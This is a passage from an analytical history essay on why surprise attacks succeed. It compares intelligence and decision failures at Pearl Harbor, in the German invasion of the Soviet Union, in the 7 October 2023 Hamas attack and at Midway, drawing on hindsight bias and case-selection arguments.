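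American equipment made the trick easier. The US Navy's station in the Philippines could usually take only a single bearing on a transmission, which gives a direction but no distance. On 22 November a bearing placed *Akagi* at Sasebo, when the ship was in a remote bay in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Hanyok counts fewer than a dozen bearings on the carriers in these weeks, but argues that these were enough because they confirmed what the Americans already believed. For decades the Japanese navy had practised keeping its main fleet at home to await an American advance across the Pacific. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had abandoned that plan early in 1941 and put all the carriers under a single command. American intelligence missed the change of strategy. On 3 November it came across the name of the new command, the First Air Fleet, but could not tell what it was.

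Rochefort and Layton later denied that the Japanese could have fooled them by radio. Hanyok replies that they did not question a single bearing in their reports before the attack. He concedes some self-deception but thinks it rested on false data that looked sound.

Low expectations of Japan also played a part. In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article the CIA later declassified, Northridge recalls a widespread American belief that Japanese pilots had poor eyesight and that Japanese industry could only copy. The belief persisted even though foreign observers in China had seen capable Japanese armies and air forces. He also remembers a professor who, relying on newspapers, said on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would raid Hawaii as a diversion. The story shows that an outsider could imagine the raid, but it is weak evidence that the raid was predictable,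 because Northridge tells it years later, does not name the professor, and does not say how many other forecasts that week were wrong.

### The case that there was little to recognise

In a 1991 article, David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued that Wohlstetter had misdiagnosed the problem, and he blamed the collection of intelligence rather than its analysis. Japan's diplomats knew nothing of the plan, and according to Kahn no message mentioning a raid on Pearl Harbor "ever went on the air, even coded". If he is right, the American analysts had no decisive signal to overlook. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), and Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), reach similar conclusions by comparing Pearl Harbor with the American success at Midway six months later. Dahl accepts that there was ample strategic warning in 1941 but argues that the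 commanders lacked specific tactical warning they could act on.

This argument depends heavily on what the Americans could read of Japanese naval communications. The Japanese fleet sent most of its secret traffic in a code it had introduced in December 1940, which Americans later called JN-25B. A clerk first looked up each word in a codebook, which gave a five-digit number. He then added a second five-digit number from another book, digit by digit and without carrying. In an example from Wilford's *Decoding Pearl Harbor* (2002), the code for the carrier *Kaga* was 01905, the added number was 00989, and the clerk transmitted 01884. A codebreaker had to strip off the added numbers and then work out what each of more than 30,000 code numbers meant.

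By December 1941 the Americans had largely solved the first problem and had barely begun on the second. Hanyok estimates that they knew the meanings of just under 4,000 code numbers, about 10 per cent of the total. Most of these were digits and stock phrases from routine reports. Hanyok compares their position to reading a foreign text with a dictionary that defines a random tenth of the words. Knowing a tenth of the code numbers therefore did not let them read a tenth of the messages.

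Historians still disagree about how far this partial knowledge went. *Breaking of JN 25* (Oleson, 2021) quotes Stephen Budiansky, who found from the codebreakers' monthly reports that at the time of the attack they had not read a single JN-25 message from the previous twelve months. Wilford cites a letter of 16 November 1941 in which Lieutenant John Lietwiler, a commander of the station in the Philippines, wrote that his unit was reading enough current traffic to keep two translators "very busy". Both may be accurate if the translators were working on fragments and ship movement reports. Wilford does not know how much of the text the unit could read, and the worksheets from 1941 are not available. Lietwiler's letter shows that the codebreakers were further along than older histories allowed, but not that anyone translated a message about the Pearl Harbor force.

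Parker, a historian at the NSA, examined messages that American codebreakers intercepted before the attack but did not decrypt until 1945 and 1946. They show that carrier crews practised with specially modified torpedoes in October and early November 1941. One message scheduled a practice launch against anchored battleships and other large warships. Three carriers were to carry extra fuel oil on deck, the navy requisitioned more tankers, and ships rehearsed refuelling at sea. Parker concludes that the messages revealed the force's objective, and that reading them in time would probably have changed the early course of the war.

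Kahn concluded that the same messages would not have revealed the attack. He was looking for a statement that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, and there is none, while Parker allowed for an analyst who could infer the target from messages about torpedoes, tankers and anchored ships. Few harbours so far from Japan held a row of American battleships, so the inference looks sound, but Parker made it knowing where Japan had attacked. An analyst in November 1941 would have had the messages in pieces, among thousands of others.

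They agree that the messages went unread because the navy had too few codebreakers. Parker adds that most of them, and most of the navy's Japanese linguists, were working on diplomatic traffic. The army and navy were competing for the White House's attention and had agreed to process that traffic on alternate days. Washington had assigned Rochefort's unit in Hawaii to a different naval code, which carried so few messages that nobody ever broke it.

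Premise 1 is therefore only partly true of Pearl Harbor. The victims had plenty of readable evidence that war was coming. But the best evidence of a raid on a distant harbour was in coded messages that nobody could decode, so it was available only in a loose sense. Under the definition used here, this was a failure of detection, whether one stresses Japanese deception, as Hanyok does, or the shortage of staff, as Parker does.

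The unread messages are one reason historians reject the theory that President Roosevelt knew of the attack and allowed it. Robert Stinnett, the theory's best-known recent advocate, relied on naval messages that he thought Americans could read in 1941. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association replies that codebreakers decrypted them only after the war. John Toland's earlier version relied on a seaman who had supposedly tracked the Japanese fleet by its radio signals. When reporters found him, he said that connecting the signals with the carriers had been guesswork. Roosevelt also could not have counted on Germany to declare war if Japan attacked, so the supposed plot might not have achieved its purpose of bringing the United States into the war in Europe.

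### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know its outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In his first experiment, students read a short account of an obscure 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the conflict had ended, and each of four other groups read that a different one of the outcomes had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

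| Outcome | Estimate by students not told the ending | Estimate by students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Whichever ending the students read, they thought it had been much more likely than the first group did, even though at least three of the four endings were untrue. They also judged the facts that fitted their ending more relevant. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students who didn't know it would. Their estimates were still too high.

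These results bear on the official inquiries. The joint committee of Congress that investigated the attack reported in 1946 that, with more imagination and a keener sense of the value of intelligence, "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target. Its members had spent months reading documents that others had selected because they concerned Pearl Harbor. If a competent officer with the whole file in November 1941 would have put the chance of a raid on Hawaii at 20 per cent, Fischhoff's results suggest that a committee that knew the outcome might have put it near 40 per cent. The results may not carry over exactly, since his students read a paragraph about an unfamiliar war and the committee had a great deal of testimony.

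Officers' later recollections are no more reliable. In 1946 Layton testified that he had told Kimmel before the attack that the carrier *Akagi* seemed to be exchanging radio messages with tankers. Some thirty years later he claimed that the station in the Philippines had misidentified the call signs and that the carrier had been silent. Whether bias or pride caused the change, it is a reason to trust what officers wrote in 1941 over what they said afterwards.

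Hindsight bias does not excuse the commanders altogether, since the case for precautions never depended on a raid being likely.

### What Kimmel and Short could have done

Whether Kimmel and Short could have predicted the raid is a separate question from whether they should have taken precautions. To predict it, they would have had to conclude that Japan would attack Hawaii around 7 December. A different commander with the same information probably would not have done so. Officials in Washington had more evidence, including the bomb plot message and the time Tokyo set for delivering its final note, and they did not predict the raid either. Layton and Rochefort later admitted they had never suspected that the carriers were part of a surprise attack.

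Sending Kimmel the bomb plot message might not have been enough to make him expect a raid. Suppose he thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a raid on Hawaii if war came, and that Tokyo was three times as likely to send such a request if it was planning a raid than if it was not. The message should then have raised his estimate to about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how an event can remain improbable even after a relevant signal. Reading the naval messages would probably have helped much more, and the navy could realistically have done so if it had moved codebreakers from diplomatic traffic early enough. The failure to predict the attack was therefore mainly a failure of detection, for which Washington was more responsible than Hawaii.

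The case for precautions rests on evidence that both commanders had. They knew from 27 November that war might come within days, and that a raid was possible, because the American fleet had practised defending against one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* suggests that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was also informative, but the war warning alone justified some readiness.

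Some precautions would have taken little effort. Short could have run his radar for longer, staffed the information centre properly, and kept aircraft dispersed with ammunition to hand. Instead, he thought the main danger was sabotage. He had the planes moved out of their protective shelters and parked close together so that sentries could guard them, and he had their ammunition boxed and stored. The fighter wing also had the weekend off. Short reported to Washington that he had taken steps against sabotage, and nobody there told him that this was not enough.

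Kimmel's seaplanes could cover only about a third of the circle around Hawaii, and constant flying would have worn out the planes and crews he needed for the war he expected. Even so, the two commanders chose to search almost none of the northern approach, which was the most likely one. Japanese intelligence noticed the gap in November. A partial search to the north might have missed the carriers, so it is hard to say that skipping it was as serious a mistake as leaving the planes in rows.

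In 1995 a Pentagon review led by Edward Dorn, an undersecretary of defense, separated the two questions in a similar way. It accepted that the commanders might not have found the carriers or prevented the attack even if they had chosen differently. But it concluded that they had enough intelligence to justify "a higher level of vigilance" and that greater readiness could have reduced the losses. It also said that Kimmel and Short should not bear the blame alone. Several senior admirals, including William Halsey, thought that the two men had done all they could. The commanders in the Philippines, despite nine hours' notice, also had about a hundred aircraft destroyed or damaged. That makes it less certain that an average replacement would have done better in Hawaii, although it does not mean the precautions were any harder to take.

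Radar detected the incoming planes 53 minutes before the first bombs fell. Fourteen American pilots took off on their own initiative during the raid and shot down ten Japanese aircraft. With a staffed information centre and a fighter wing on alert, many more pilots could have been in the air when the attack began.

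## Whether leaders dismissed the warnings they received

The second premise of the decision-failure thesis is that a warning reached leaders who had the authority and the time to respond. The best evidence about Pearl Harbor produced no warning because nobody could read it. By June 1941, however, Soviet agents had reported that Germany was about to invade, and Stalin rejected the report in front of the men who brought it. Israel in 2023 also had detailed evidence of how Hamas might attack, but intelligence officers and military commanders discounted it before the cabinet had anything to decide.

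### The warnings that reached Moscow

German troops crossed the Soviet border at first light on 22 June 1941. Within hours they held every bridge over the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians. They captured Soviet soldiers in their barracks, and the Luftwaffe destroyed Soviet planes on the ground, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history of the war.

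Germany had assigned about three million men to the invasion of the Soviet Union, too many to hide. According to Stine's (1974) review of Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa*, Whaley listed 84 warning reports that he believed had reached Soviet intelligence. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, gives the number as 87 and describes them as warnings that Stalin himself received. That is a bigger claim, because intelligence services do not pass on everything they collect. Whaley could not check how much Stalin saw. He recalls in *Stratagem* (1969, reprinted 2007) that he had finished his research before the British and American governments began to open their secret wartime files. Murphy, a retired CIA officer, could later use three published collections of Soviet documents, though their editors had been selective.

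Some warnings came from foreign governments. In March 1941 Sumner Welles, the American under secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador that the State Department had authentic information about a German plan to attack the Soviet Union. Churchill also tried to alert Stalin, as did the German ambassador in Moscow. Other warnings came from Soviet agents. The intelligence station in Prague reported German units and equipment moving toward the border. On 20 June Soviet military intelligence received a telegram from Sofia warning that a clash was possible on 21 or 22 June, according to the catalogue in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy working as a German newspaperman in Tokyo, is famously said to have radioed on 15 June that war would begin on the 22nd. The US Army history takes his words from a 1975 Soviet book, and some historians have since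 doubted that he gave the date.

The clearest evidence that a warning reached Stalin personally comes from Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the Soviet security service. In Fitin (2015), *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a translation of a memoir he wrote in 1970, he recalls that his Berlin station reported on 16 June that Hitler had decided to attack on the 22nd. The next day Stalin summoned Fitin and his superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, and asked about the source. Fitin answered that he was a German opponent of fascism who worked in the Air Ministry, was very well informed, and had given them no reason to doubt him. Stalin replied, "Disinformation! You are free to go." The two men cabled Berlin to have the report checked, but the invasion began before they had an answer.

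Fitin wrote this nearly thirty years later, for an anniversary of the service he had led, and he had reason to remember its warning as precise. The text of the report that Russian archives later published says that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time, but it gives no date. It was still a tactical warning from a well-placed source, delivered to the one man who could order the whole army to prepare. The second premise therefore holds more firmly for the Soviet Union in 1941 than for almost any other surprise attack.

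### The explanation Germany supplied

In *Directive No. 21* (1940), his order to prepare the invasion, Hitler warned that Germany would suffer serious political and military disadvantages if anyone discovered the preparations. His commanders could not conceal the troops, so they gave other governments false explanations for their presence. At first they spread word that the troops in the east were on manoeuvres for an invasion of Britain. According to the historian Earl Ziemke in *Stalin Deceived*, the German high command also simulated preparations for a landing from France and Norway from February 1941, in operations called Shark and Harpoon. Murphy prints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing, and gives his word as a head of state that he will not attack. The letters may not be authentic. Steury finds them hard to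 dismiss, while a reviewer for HistoryNet thinks Murphy's brief treatment raises more questions than it answers.

As the build-up grew, a different rumour became more useful to Germany: that Hitler was massing troops to extort concessions and would present an ultimatum before he attacked. Soviet agents reported both that war was coming and that Hitler would make demands. The military history website Weapons and Warfare points out that if Hitler meant to make demands, war was not inevitable.

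The ultimatum story worked because it explained nearly all the evidence of an attack. Suppose Stalin thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Hitler would make demands first and a 30 per cent chance that he would attack without warning. He would expect more German divisions at the border in either case, so reports of more divisions should not have changed his estimate, however many he received and however reliable they were. Whaley's total therefore overstates the strength of the evidence. Only information that Hitler would attack without making demands could separate the two explanations, and Stalin had much less of that.

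The story was also plausible, since Hitler had won territory by threats before. Early in 1941 the British government dismissed talk of a war in the east as wishful thinking. Stalin was sure that Hitler would not turn on him before dealing with Britain. He also had no particular reason to trust Churchill, who would gain an ally if Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Some warnings deserved little weight. Steury argues that German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily connected with an attack, and he calls the German ambassador's tip "bizarre".

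Whaley's emphasis on deception also rests on a wider study of 61 battles in which the attacker achieved strategic surprise. According to an article published by the CIA, he attributed only four of these surprises to the attacker keeping its preparations secret. If he is right, victims of surprise attacks usually have some signs that an attack is coming.

Stalin was right that his intelligence contained disinformation. His mistake was to judge which parts were false only by whether he wanted to believe them. He seems never to have been as suspicious of the rumoured ultimatum as he was of Fitin's source, although Germany had more reason to plant that rumour than an opponent of Hitler had to invent an invasion.

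### What Stalin ordered and what he refused

Many accounts have Stalin doing nothing until the bombs fell. The US Army history, which draws on Soviet official histories and generals' memoirs, describes a good deal of activity:

| Date in 1941 | Order or request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | The General Staff orders 28 divisions and four army headquarters to the west | Armies from the interior still arriving on 21 June |
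| Late May | The army calls up nearly 800,000 reservists | About 5 million men under arms |
| 14 June | The defence commissar and the chief of the General Staff ask to put the frontier troops on alert | Stalin refuses |
| 14–19 June | Moscow orders frontier commands to set up wartime command posts and camouflage airfields | The Luftwaffe still destroys planes on the ground |
| From 15 June | Frontier divisions start moving to their positions near the border | Only some are in place on the 22nd |
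| Night of 21 June | Moscow sends a war alert | Some commands do not receive it before the attack |

Stalin allowed preparations that he thought Germany would not notice or mind, but refused those that might give Hitler an excuse to attack. Soviet forces let German reconnaissance aircraft fly deep into Soviet territory, partly to show Berlin that the Soviet Union was not about to attack. When Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, asked for an alert on 14 June, Stalin replied, "That means war. Do you understand that or not?" He wanted time to finish rearming, which he had told his generals in January would take another eighteen months to two years.

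On the evening of 21 June, Timoshenko and Zhukov told Stalin that a German sergeant major had crossed the border and said the attack would begin the next morning. They brought a draft order for troops near the border to man their positions. According to Ziemke, Stalin suggested that the Germans might have sent the man to provoke that response. Stalin substituted a message that told commanders to expect provocations and possible sudden blows but to take no other measures without special orders. In the US Army history's account, the final directive was somewhat stronger and told units near the border to man their firing points secretly during the night. In either version, commanders had at most a few hours before the attack.

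Stalin's generals had also made a serious mistake in assuming that a war would begin with limited fighting on the border while both sides mobilised. Zhukov recalled that they expected this period to last several days, and other Soviet commanders said ten to twenty. Germany attacked with its main forces on the first morning. Most of the first line of Soviet divisions was in barracks up to thirty miles from the border, and no division was at full strength. An alert on 14 June would have helped these troops, but it would not have given them a plan for the attack that came.

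Czak (2014) makes the best defense of Stalin in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*. Czak finds that the Soviet intelligence picture was "muddled, conflicting, and often easy to discount" until it became clearer at the beginning of June, and argues that by then it was probably too late for the Soviet Union to react without Germany's knowledge. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson similarly says that the warnings gave different dates and that Stalin's agencies sometimes contradicted one another.

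This is a good defence of Stalin's failure to mobilise fully, which would have taken weeks and which Germany would certainly have seen, but a poor one of his refusal to put the frontier troops on alert. Crews can disperse aircraft and soldiers can leave their barracks in a day or two. It is also unclear why it would have hurt the Soviet Union if Germany had noticed these steps, since Hitler had worried about losing surprise. Stalin feared that an alert would provoke a war he might otherwise avoid, and he did not know that Hitler had settled on the invasion months earlier. But even on his own view of the risks, he was gambling his air force and frontier armies on the assumption that Hitler would make demands before attacking.

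### The evidence before 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan for the 7 October attack more than a year in advance. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the document, which Israeli officials called Jericho Wall, was about forty pages long. It described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas did all of this in the attack. The plan gave no date, and Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, dismissed it as aspirational.

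In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that resembled the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. She disagreed in writing, but the exchange reached only a few officers. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, writing for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI) in London, list daily drone flights, practice assaults on replicas of Israeli bases and vehicles, and Hamas operatives laying explosives along the border among the warning signs. Foreign partners had also told Israel to expect "something big". By one account they cite, senior Israeli intelligence officials disregarded the reports because they assumed that Hamas would avoid anything that might bring retaliation.

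During the night before the attack, Israeli agencies noticed that Hamas members in Gaza had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, and Ronen Bar, head of the Shin Bet internal security service, took part in consultations before dawn and thought an exercise was more likely than an attack. The Shin Bet sent a small team to the south, but the army did not put the border on full alert. Nobody woke Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu until the attack had begun.

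The Israeli military published the main findings of its own investigations in February 2025. They describe a belief, held for years, that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza and could at worst launch a ground raid by some dozens of men at a few points. Shapira, a retired intelligence colonel whose study the military published later that year, puts the intelligence failure first. He also blames intelligence and the senior command together for failing to notice that their ideas about deterring Hamas and defending the border no longer fitted the facts. Because the military was judging itself, its admissions of fault are more credible than its silence about others. It did not investigate the cabinet, and Shapira's study does not cover political leaders.

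The Israeli military later disclosed that it had written to Netanyahu four times between March and July 2023 to say that Israel's enemies saw an opportunity in the country's internal quarrel over judicial reform. His office answered that the letters contained no prediction of an attack from Gaza. Both statements can be true, because a letter saying that enemies are encouraged is a very general strategic warning and would not have shown a prime minister that he needed to reinforce the Gaza border. His governments had also let Qatari money into Gaza in the hope of keeping Hamas quiet, so politicians held the same belief as the officers who misread the evidence, and their policy depended on it.

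Nothing in the published record shows that Netanyahu received a specific warning and refused to act on it. Major General Aharon Haliva, who led military intelligence, accepted blame on behalf of his service days after the attack, saying "we failed to warn".

The last night is harder to classify, because Halevi had the authority to put the border on alert himself and had seen the signs. The signs were weak, and his own intelligence service had told him for years that Hamas did not want a war. But an alert would have meant little more than lost sleep on a holiday morning for the troops involved. If any senior Israeli leaders made a failure of decision in the strict sense, it was the commanders that night.

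### Why people disbelieve a warning

Stalin and the Israeli officers each had a settled belief about what the enemy wanted. People need such beliefs to make sense of thousands of reports. These beliefs also had a good record, since Germany had kept the peace with the Soviet Union for almost two years and Hamas had stayed out of some recent fighting in Gaza. Shapira cites Handel's observation that victims of surprise often prefer the status quo and assume the adversary does too.

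A settled belief does the most harm when people use it to explain away reports one at a time. An analyst might think there is a 5 per cent chance that Hamas is preparing a large attack, then receive five independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. Together, they should raise her estimate to about 63 per cent. If she decides after each report that the activity was probably just training, and goes back to 5 per cent before reading the next, she will still be at 5 per cent at the end, even though each judgement was defensible on its own. The calculation depends on the reports being independent, so it fits the drones, replicas and explosives on the Gaza border better than it fits Stalin's reports, many of which repeated what Germany had planted.

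Shapira borrows a distinction from the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir that shows why such beliefs are hard to correct. In a situational surprise, the enemy does something unexpected that still fits the victim's picture of the world, such as attacking on a Tuesday when the victim expected Thursday. In a fundamental surprise, that picture is wrong. Lanir argued that the 1973 war was a fundamental surprise for Israel because it exposed a mistaken idea of the country's own strength. More reports can correct a mistaken date, but correcting the picture requires someone to ask whether deterrence still works, and the people best placed to ask are often those who designed the policy.

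The need for cognitive closure is a person's desire for a definite answer and discomfort with ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure settle on an early answer and give little weight to later information. In a 2003 article in *Political Psychology*, the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski applied this idea to the 1973 war. They argued that Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, and Yona Bandman, his chief analyst on Egypt, had an unusually strong need for closure. Zeira thought he owed his superiors a clear estimate, and the one he gave them was wrong.

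The theory explains how two officers could settle a question for a whole government, but the evidence for it has limits. Nobody tested either man's need for closure in 1973, so the diagnosis rests on testimony and behaviour that researchers interpreted after the disaster. Some intelligence chiefs were surely just as stubborn but happened to be right, and researchers have not written articles about them. The theory also explains little about Stalin, whose real beliefs, as Steury remarks, historians may never establish.

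Leaders also affect what their subordinates dare to report. Ivan Proskurov, who headed Soviet military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's preconceptions, and his career prospered. Fitin remembered that he and Merkulov were afraid on their way to the Kremlin, since anyone who displeased Stalin could end up in "quite an unenviable position". The purges had also stripped the service of experience. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow recalled almost all its intelligence chiefs abroad and punished many of them. Fitin joined foreign intelligence in October 1938 and was running it seven months later. According to the University of Cambridge, the historian Jonathan Haslam argues that repression and backward technology damaged Soviet intelligence itself and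 left Stalin unprepared.

Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence services served him well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. That is too generous to the services if Golikov was doctoring reports. Stalin would still be solely responsible, because he had chosen Golikov and taught everyone else that honest reporting was dangerous. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky also thinks that Stalin's dismissal of the intelligence makes sense only in light of his despotic rule, according to ISSF's *Roundtable XX 30*. In such a system, a warning can fail to reach the leader because of a decision he made years earlier.

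Israeli analysts did not risk their lives by disagreeing, and the analyst in Unit 8200 put her objections in writing, but a colonel outranked her and could end the discussion by saying he was not persuaded. Shapira describes a milder form of the Soviet problem, in which intelligence officers confirm, even without orders, what commanders already believe about the success of their own deterrence.

Each part of a government may assume that another part is watching. In 1973 Israel had special devices for listening to Egyptian communications, but it seldom switched them on for fear that Egypt would find them. Bar-Joseph has argued that Zeira let his superiors believe the devices were in use in the days before the war. The defence minister and the chief of staff were therefore reassured when they heard of no warning from the devices, which were not in use.

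Before October 2023 the assumption was part of Israeli doctrine. Shapira quotes a proposal by Gadi Eizenkot, a former chief of staff, and Gabi Siboni, who wrote that timely warning "eliminates the need for constant readiness". Relying on warning saves a small country a great deal of money and reserve duty, but it also makes the readiness of the army at the border depend on the warning it expects to get. When intelligence officers decided that Hamas was deterred, the troops had no separate reason to be ready, and the politicians, hearing nothing alarming from either, had no reason to ask questions. Haim Bar-Lev, another former chief of staff, had argued in the 1980s that the chief of staff must judge the likelihood of war for himself. Moshe Ya'alon, who had been both chief of staff and defence minister, held that a policymaker who adopts an intelligence assessment becomes responsible for it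 too.

### What would have changed the outcome

The two cases come apart when one asks whether a different leader, or the same leader with better information, would have acted.

The Soviet case offers unusually direct evidence of what different leaders would have done. Timoshenko and Zhukov asked for an alert on 14 June and brought a draft order on the 21st, though they probably had less information than Stalin. The account of the 14 June request comes from Zhukov, who had a reputation to protect, and neither man carried the political responsibility for starting a war. Even so, a competent leader without Stalin's fixed idea about Hitler would probably have let them alert the frontier.

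Better information would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. He had a source inside the German Air Ministry, and a deserter had given the morning of the attack. He might have dismissed even a copy of Hitler's signed order as another forgery. The surprise was mainly a failure of decision, and a larger network of agents would not have prevented it. The remedy would have been to give someone other than Stalin the power to move troops into position and disperse aircraft. Soviet officers could not safely ask for that, so tracing a failure to the leader does not always point to a reform anyone can carry out.

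For Israel, the answers depend on whose decision is in question. A different prime minister who was also asleep and had the same general letters in his files would have done nothing that night. Netanyahu would very probably have acted if his intelligence chiefs had told him on 6 October that Hamas was about to carry out its plan, since no Israeli leader could expect to survive ignoring them. The failure at cabinet level was therefore one of detection. In the military command, either a different commander or a clearer warning might have made the difference. A more cautious chief of staff could have alerted the border because of the SIM cards, and Halevi might have done so himself if officers had taken the July analysis seriously and presented it to him as something Hamas was likely to do.

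The remedies for Israel therefore lie below the cabinet. Analysts need a way to take a disagreement past an officer who rejects it. Someone with no stake in the policy needs to ask regularly whether the enemy is still deterred. Border units need enough soldiers to survive an attack that comes without warning. A rule requiring the Israeli cabinet to answer every specific warning would have made no difference on 7 October because no such warning had reached it, even though commentators say leaders ignored the warnings in both disasters.

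## What averted attacks show

Nearly every case that writers cite for the decision-failure thesis is an attack that succeeded, including Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the Hamas attack of 2023. Scholars picked these cases because they ended in surprise, so even better records of them cannot show whether officials ignored warnings just as often when no attack succeeded. If they did, ignored warnings cannot explain why some attacks succeeded.

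Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. Suppose there are 100 planned attacks, of which 20 surprise the victim and 80 come to nothing. A historian studies only the 20, finds that officials ignored a warning in 18 of them, and blames the officials. Those 20 cases can't show whether ignoring a warning made an attack more likely to succeed, because that also depends on the other 80. If officials ignored a warning in 72 of the 80, attacks succeeded one time in five whether or not anyone ignored a warning. If they ignored one in only 8 of the 80, attacks succeeded in 18 of the 26 cases with an ignored warning and in 2 of the 74 without one.

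*Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief by Erik Dahl, quotes James Wirtz's "first law of intelligence failure", which holds that after a surprise attack, it always turns out that there was intelligence in the pipeline. The same may be true of attacks that failed, but commissions seldom investigate those. Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn left a similar gap in *Constructing Cassandra* (2013), where they traced the CIA's failures to its culture and set its successes aside as non-events. Randy Burkett of the CIA's history staff objected in a 2017 review that they never asked why the same culture had not prevented the successes. The same objection could apply to explanations based on leaders' psychology, since leaders who act on warnings have preconceptions too.

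Averted attacks are harder to study than successful ones. Some leave a record because the attacker meets a prepared defender or the police arrest the plotters first. But an attacker who sees that the victim is prepared may call off the attack and leave historians nothing to find. Gat defends his list of thirteen successful surprises by arguing that historians know the wars of the twentieth century too well to have missed failed attempts. He also finds it remarkable that every decision to go ahead led to success. Neither point accounts for attackers who held back. If attackers strike only when the victim looks unready, we should expect a long run of successes, which is little evidence of how often warnings work.

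### Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor

In his 1987 book, Levite dealt with the selection problem by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, where the Americans knew that the Japanese fleet was coming. Japan still attacked Midway, so the Americans averted the surprise but not the attack.

In the spring of 1942 Rochefort's unit in Hawaii was working on JN-25, the fleet code from which the Americans had learned almost nothing before the war. By May the unit could read some of the messages and, according to the National WWII Museum, concluded that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway, an atoll about 1,300 miles northwest of Oahu. The Japanese called the target "AF" in the messages, and the codebreakers had to infer what that meant.

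Some analysts in Washington doubted that the target, AF, was Midway, so Rochefort's unit arranged a test. The garrison there was told by undersea cable, which Japan could not overhear, to radio in plain English that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the Americans decoded a Japanese report that AF was short of water, which Japan would hardly have sent if AF had been anywhere else. Few of the dozens of reports Stalin received from his agents distinguished so clearly between his two explanations for the German build-up.

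The two offices also disagreed about the date. Hawaii expected the attack in the first days of June, while Washington tended to expect it later. In *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, Safford (2020) argues for trusting the early date. If the fleet prepared for 3 June and nothing happened, the navy might look silly, but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it did not prepare and the Japanese came, the result would be another Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, sided with Rochefort against Redman and Wenger, who led the opposing view in Washington. Redman had replaced Safford as head of the navy's codebreaking office there early in 1942, so Safford was not a neutral witness, but few historians dispute that Rochefort was right.

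Nimitz had reason to believe the warning, because the test had confirmed the place and the same analysts had helped him anticipate a Japanese advance in the Coral Sea a few weeks earlier. His plan could also tolerate an error in the date. He recalled a carrier force from the South Pacific, and it refuelled at Pearl Harbor and sailed on 28 May. The damaged carrier *Yorktown* was ready on the 30th, and the two groups met at sea on 2 June. Layton was still the fleet's intelligence officer, and according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), the Japanese carriers were sighted only nine days after his forecast. That was just long enough to repair *Yorktown* and assemble three carriers. Japan lost four carriers in the battle and the United States lost one.

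Even this warning drew some distrust because it was so precise. General Marshall later recalled his unease when a Japanese unit gave Midway as its future postal address, which seemed too obvious to be genuine. A leader inclined to suspect a trick, as Stalin was, might not have acted on the warning.

### What Levite and Betts disagreed about

Betts criticized Levite's book in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), and Levite replied in the same issue of *International Studies Quarterly*. The Forge, an Australian defence website, places Betts, Wirtz and Handel in an orthodox school that regards surprise as an inherent feature of an unpredictable international system. Levite is the usual example of the revisionist school, which holds that good enough information can prevent surprise.

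Levite's strongest point is that much stayed the same between Pearl Harbor and Midway. Rochefort and Layton faced the same navy from the same base, and Layton still briefed the fleet's commander. The most noticeable change was that they could read much more of the enemy's plan. If leaders' preconceptions caused most surprises, we would expect leaders to disregard good information fairly often, but at Midway they did not.

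The best argument on Betts's side is that by June 1942 the two countries were at war. Nimitz did not have to decide whether Japan would dare to attack the United States or whether moving his ships would provoke a war. Those are the hardest questions for a leader in peacetime, and Stalin got both wrong. Gat reports that surprise attacks during wars have a mixed record, unlike those that open wars, and attributes this partly to greater alertness once fighting has begun. Pearl Harbor also had a new commander, and the raid had taught everyone there to take warnings seriously. So much changed at once that we cannot tell from two cases which change mattered most.

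Levite's conclusion also depends on information that the United States could not have counted on having. Japan delayed a change of codebook until late May 1942. If the change had happened on schedule, Rochefort's unit would probably have lost track of the operation before it could work out the date. Midway therefore shows that leaders can act on a precise warning in wartime, but not that a government at peace could get one by spending more, or that its leaders would believe it.

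### Dahl's two conditions

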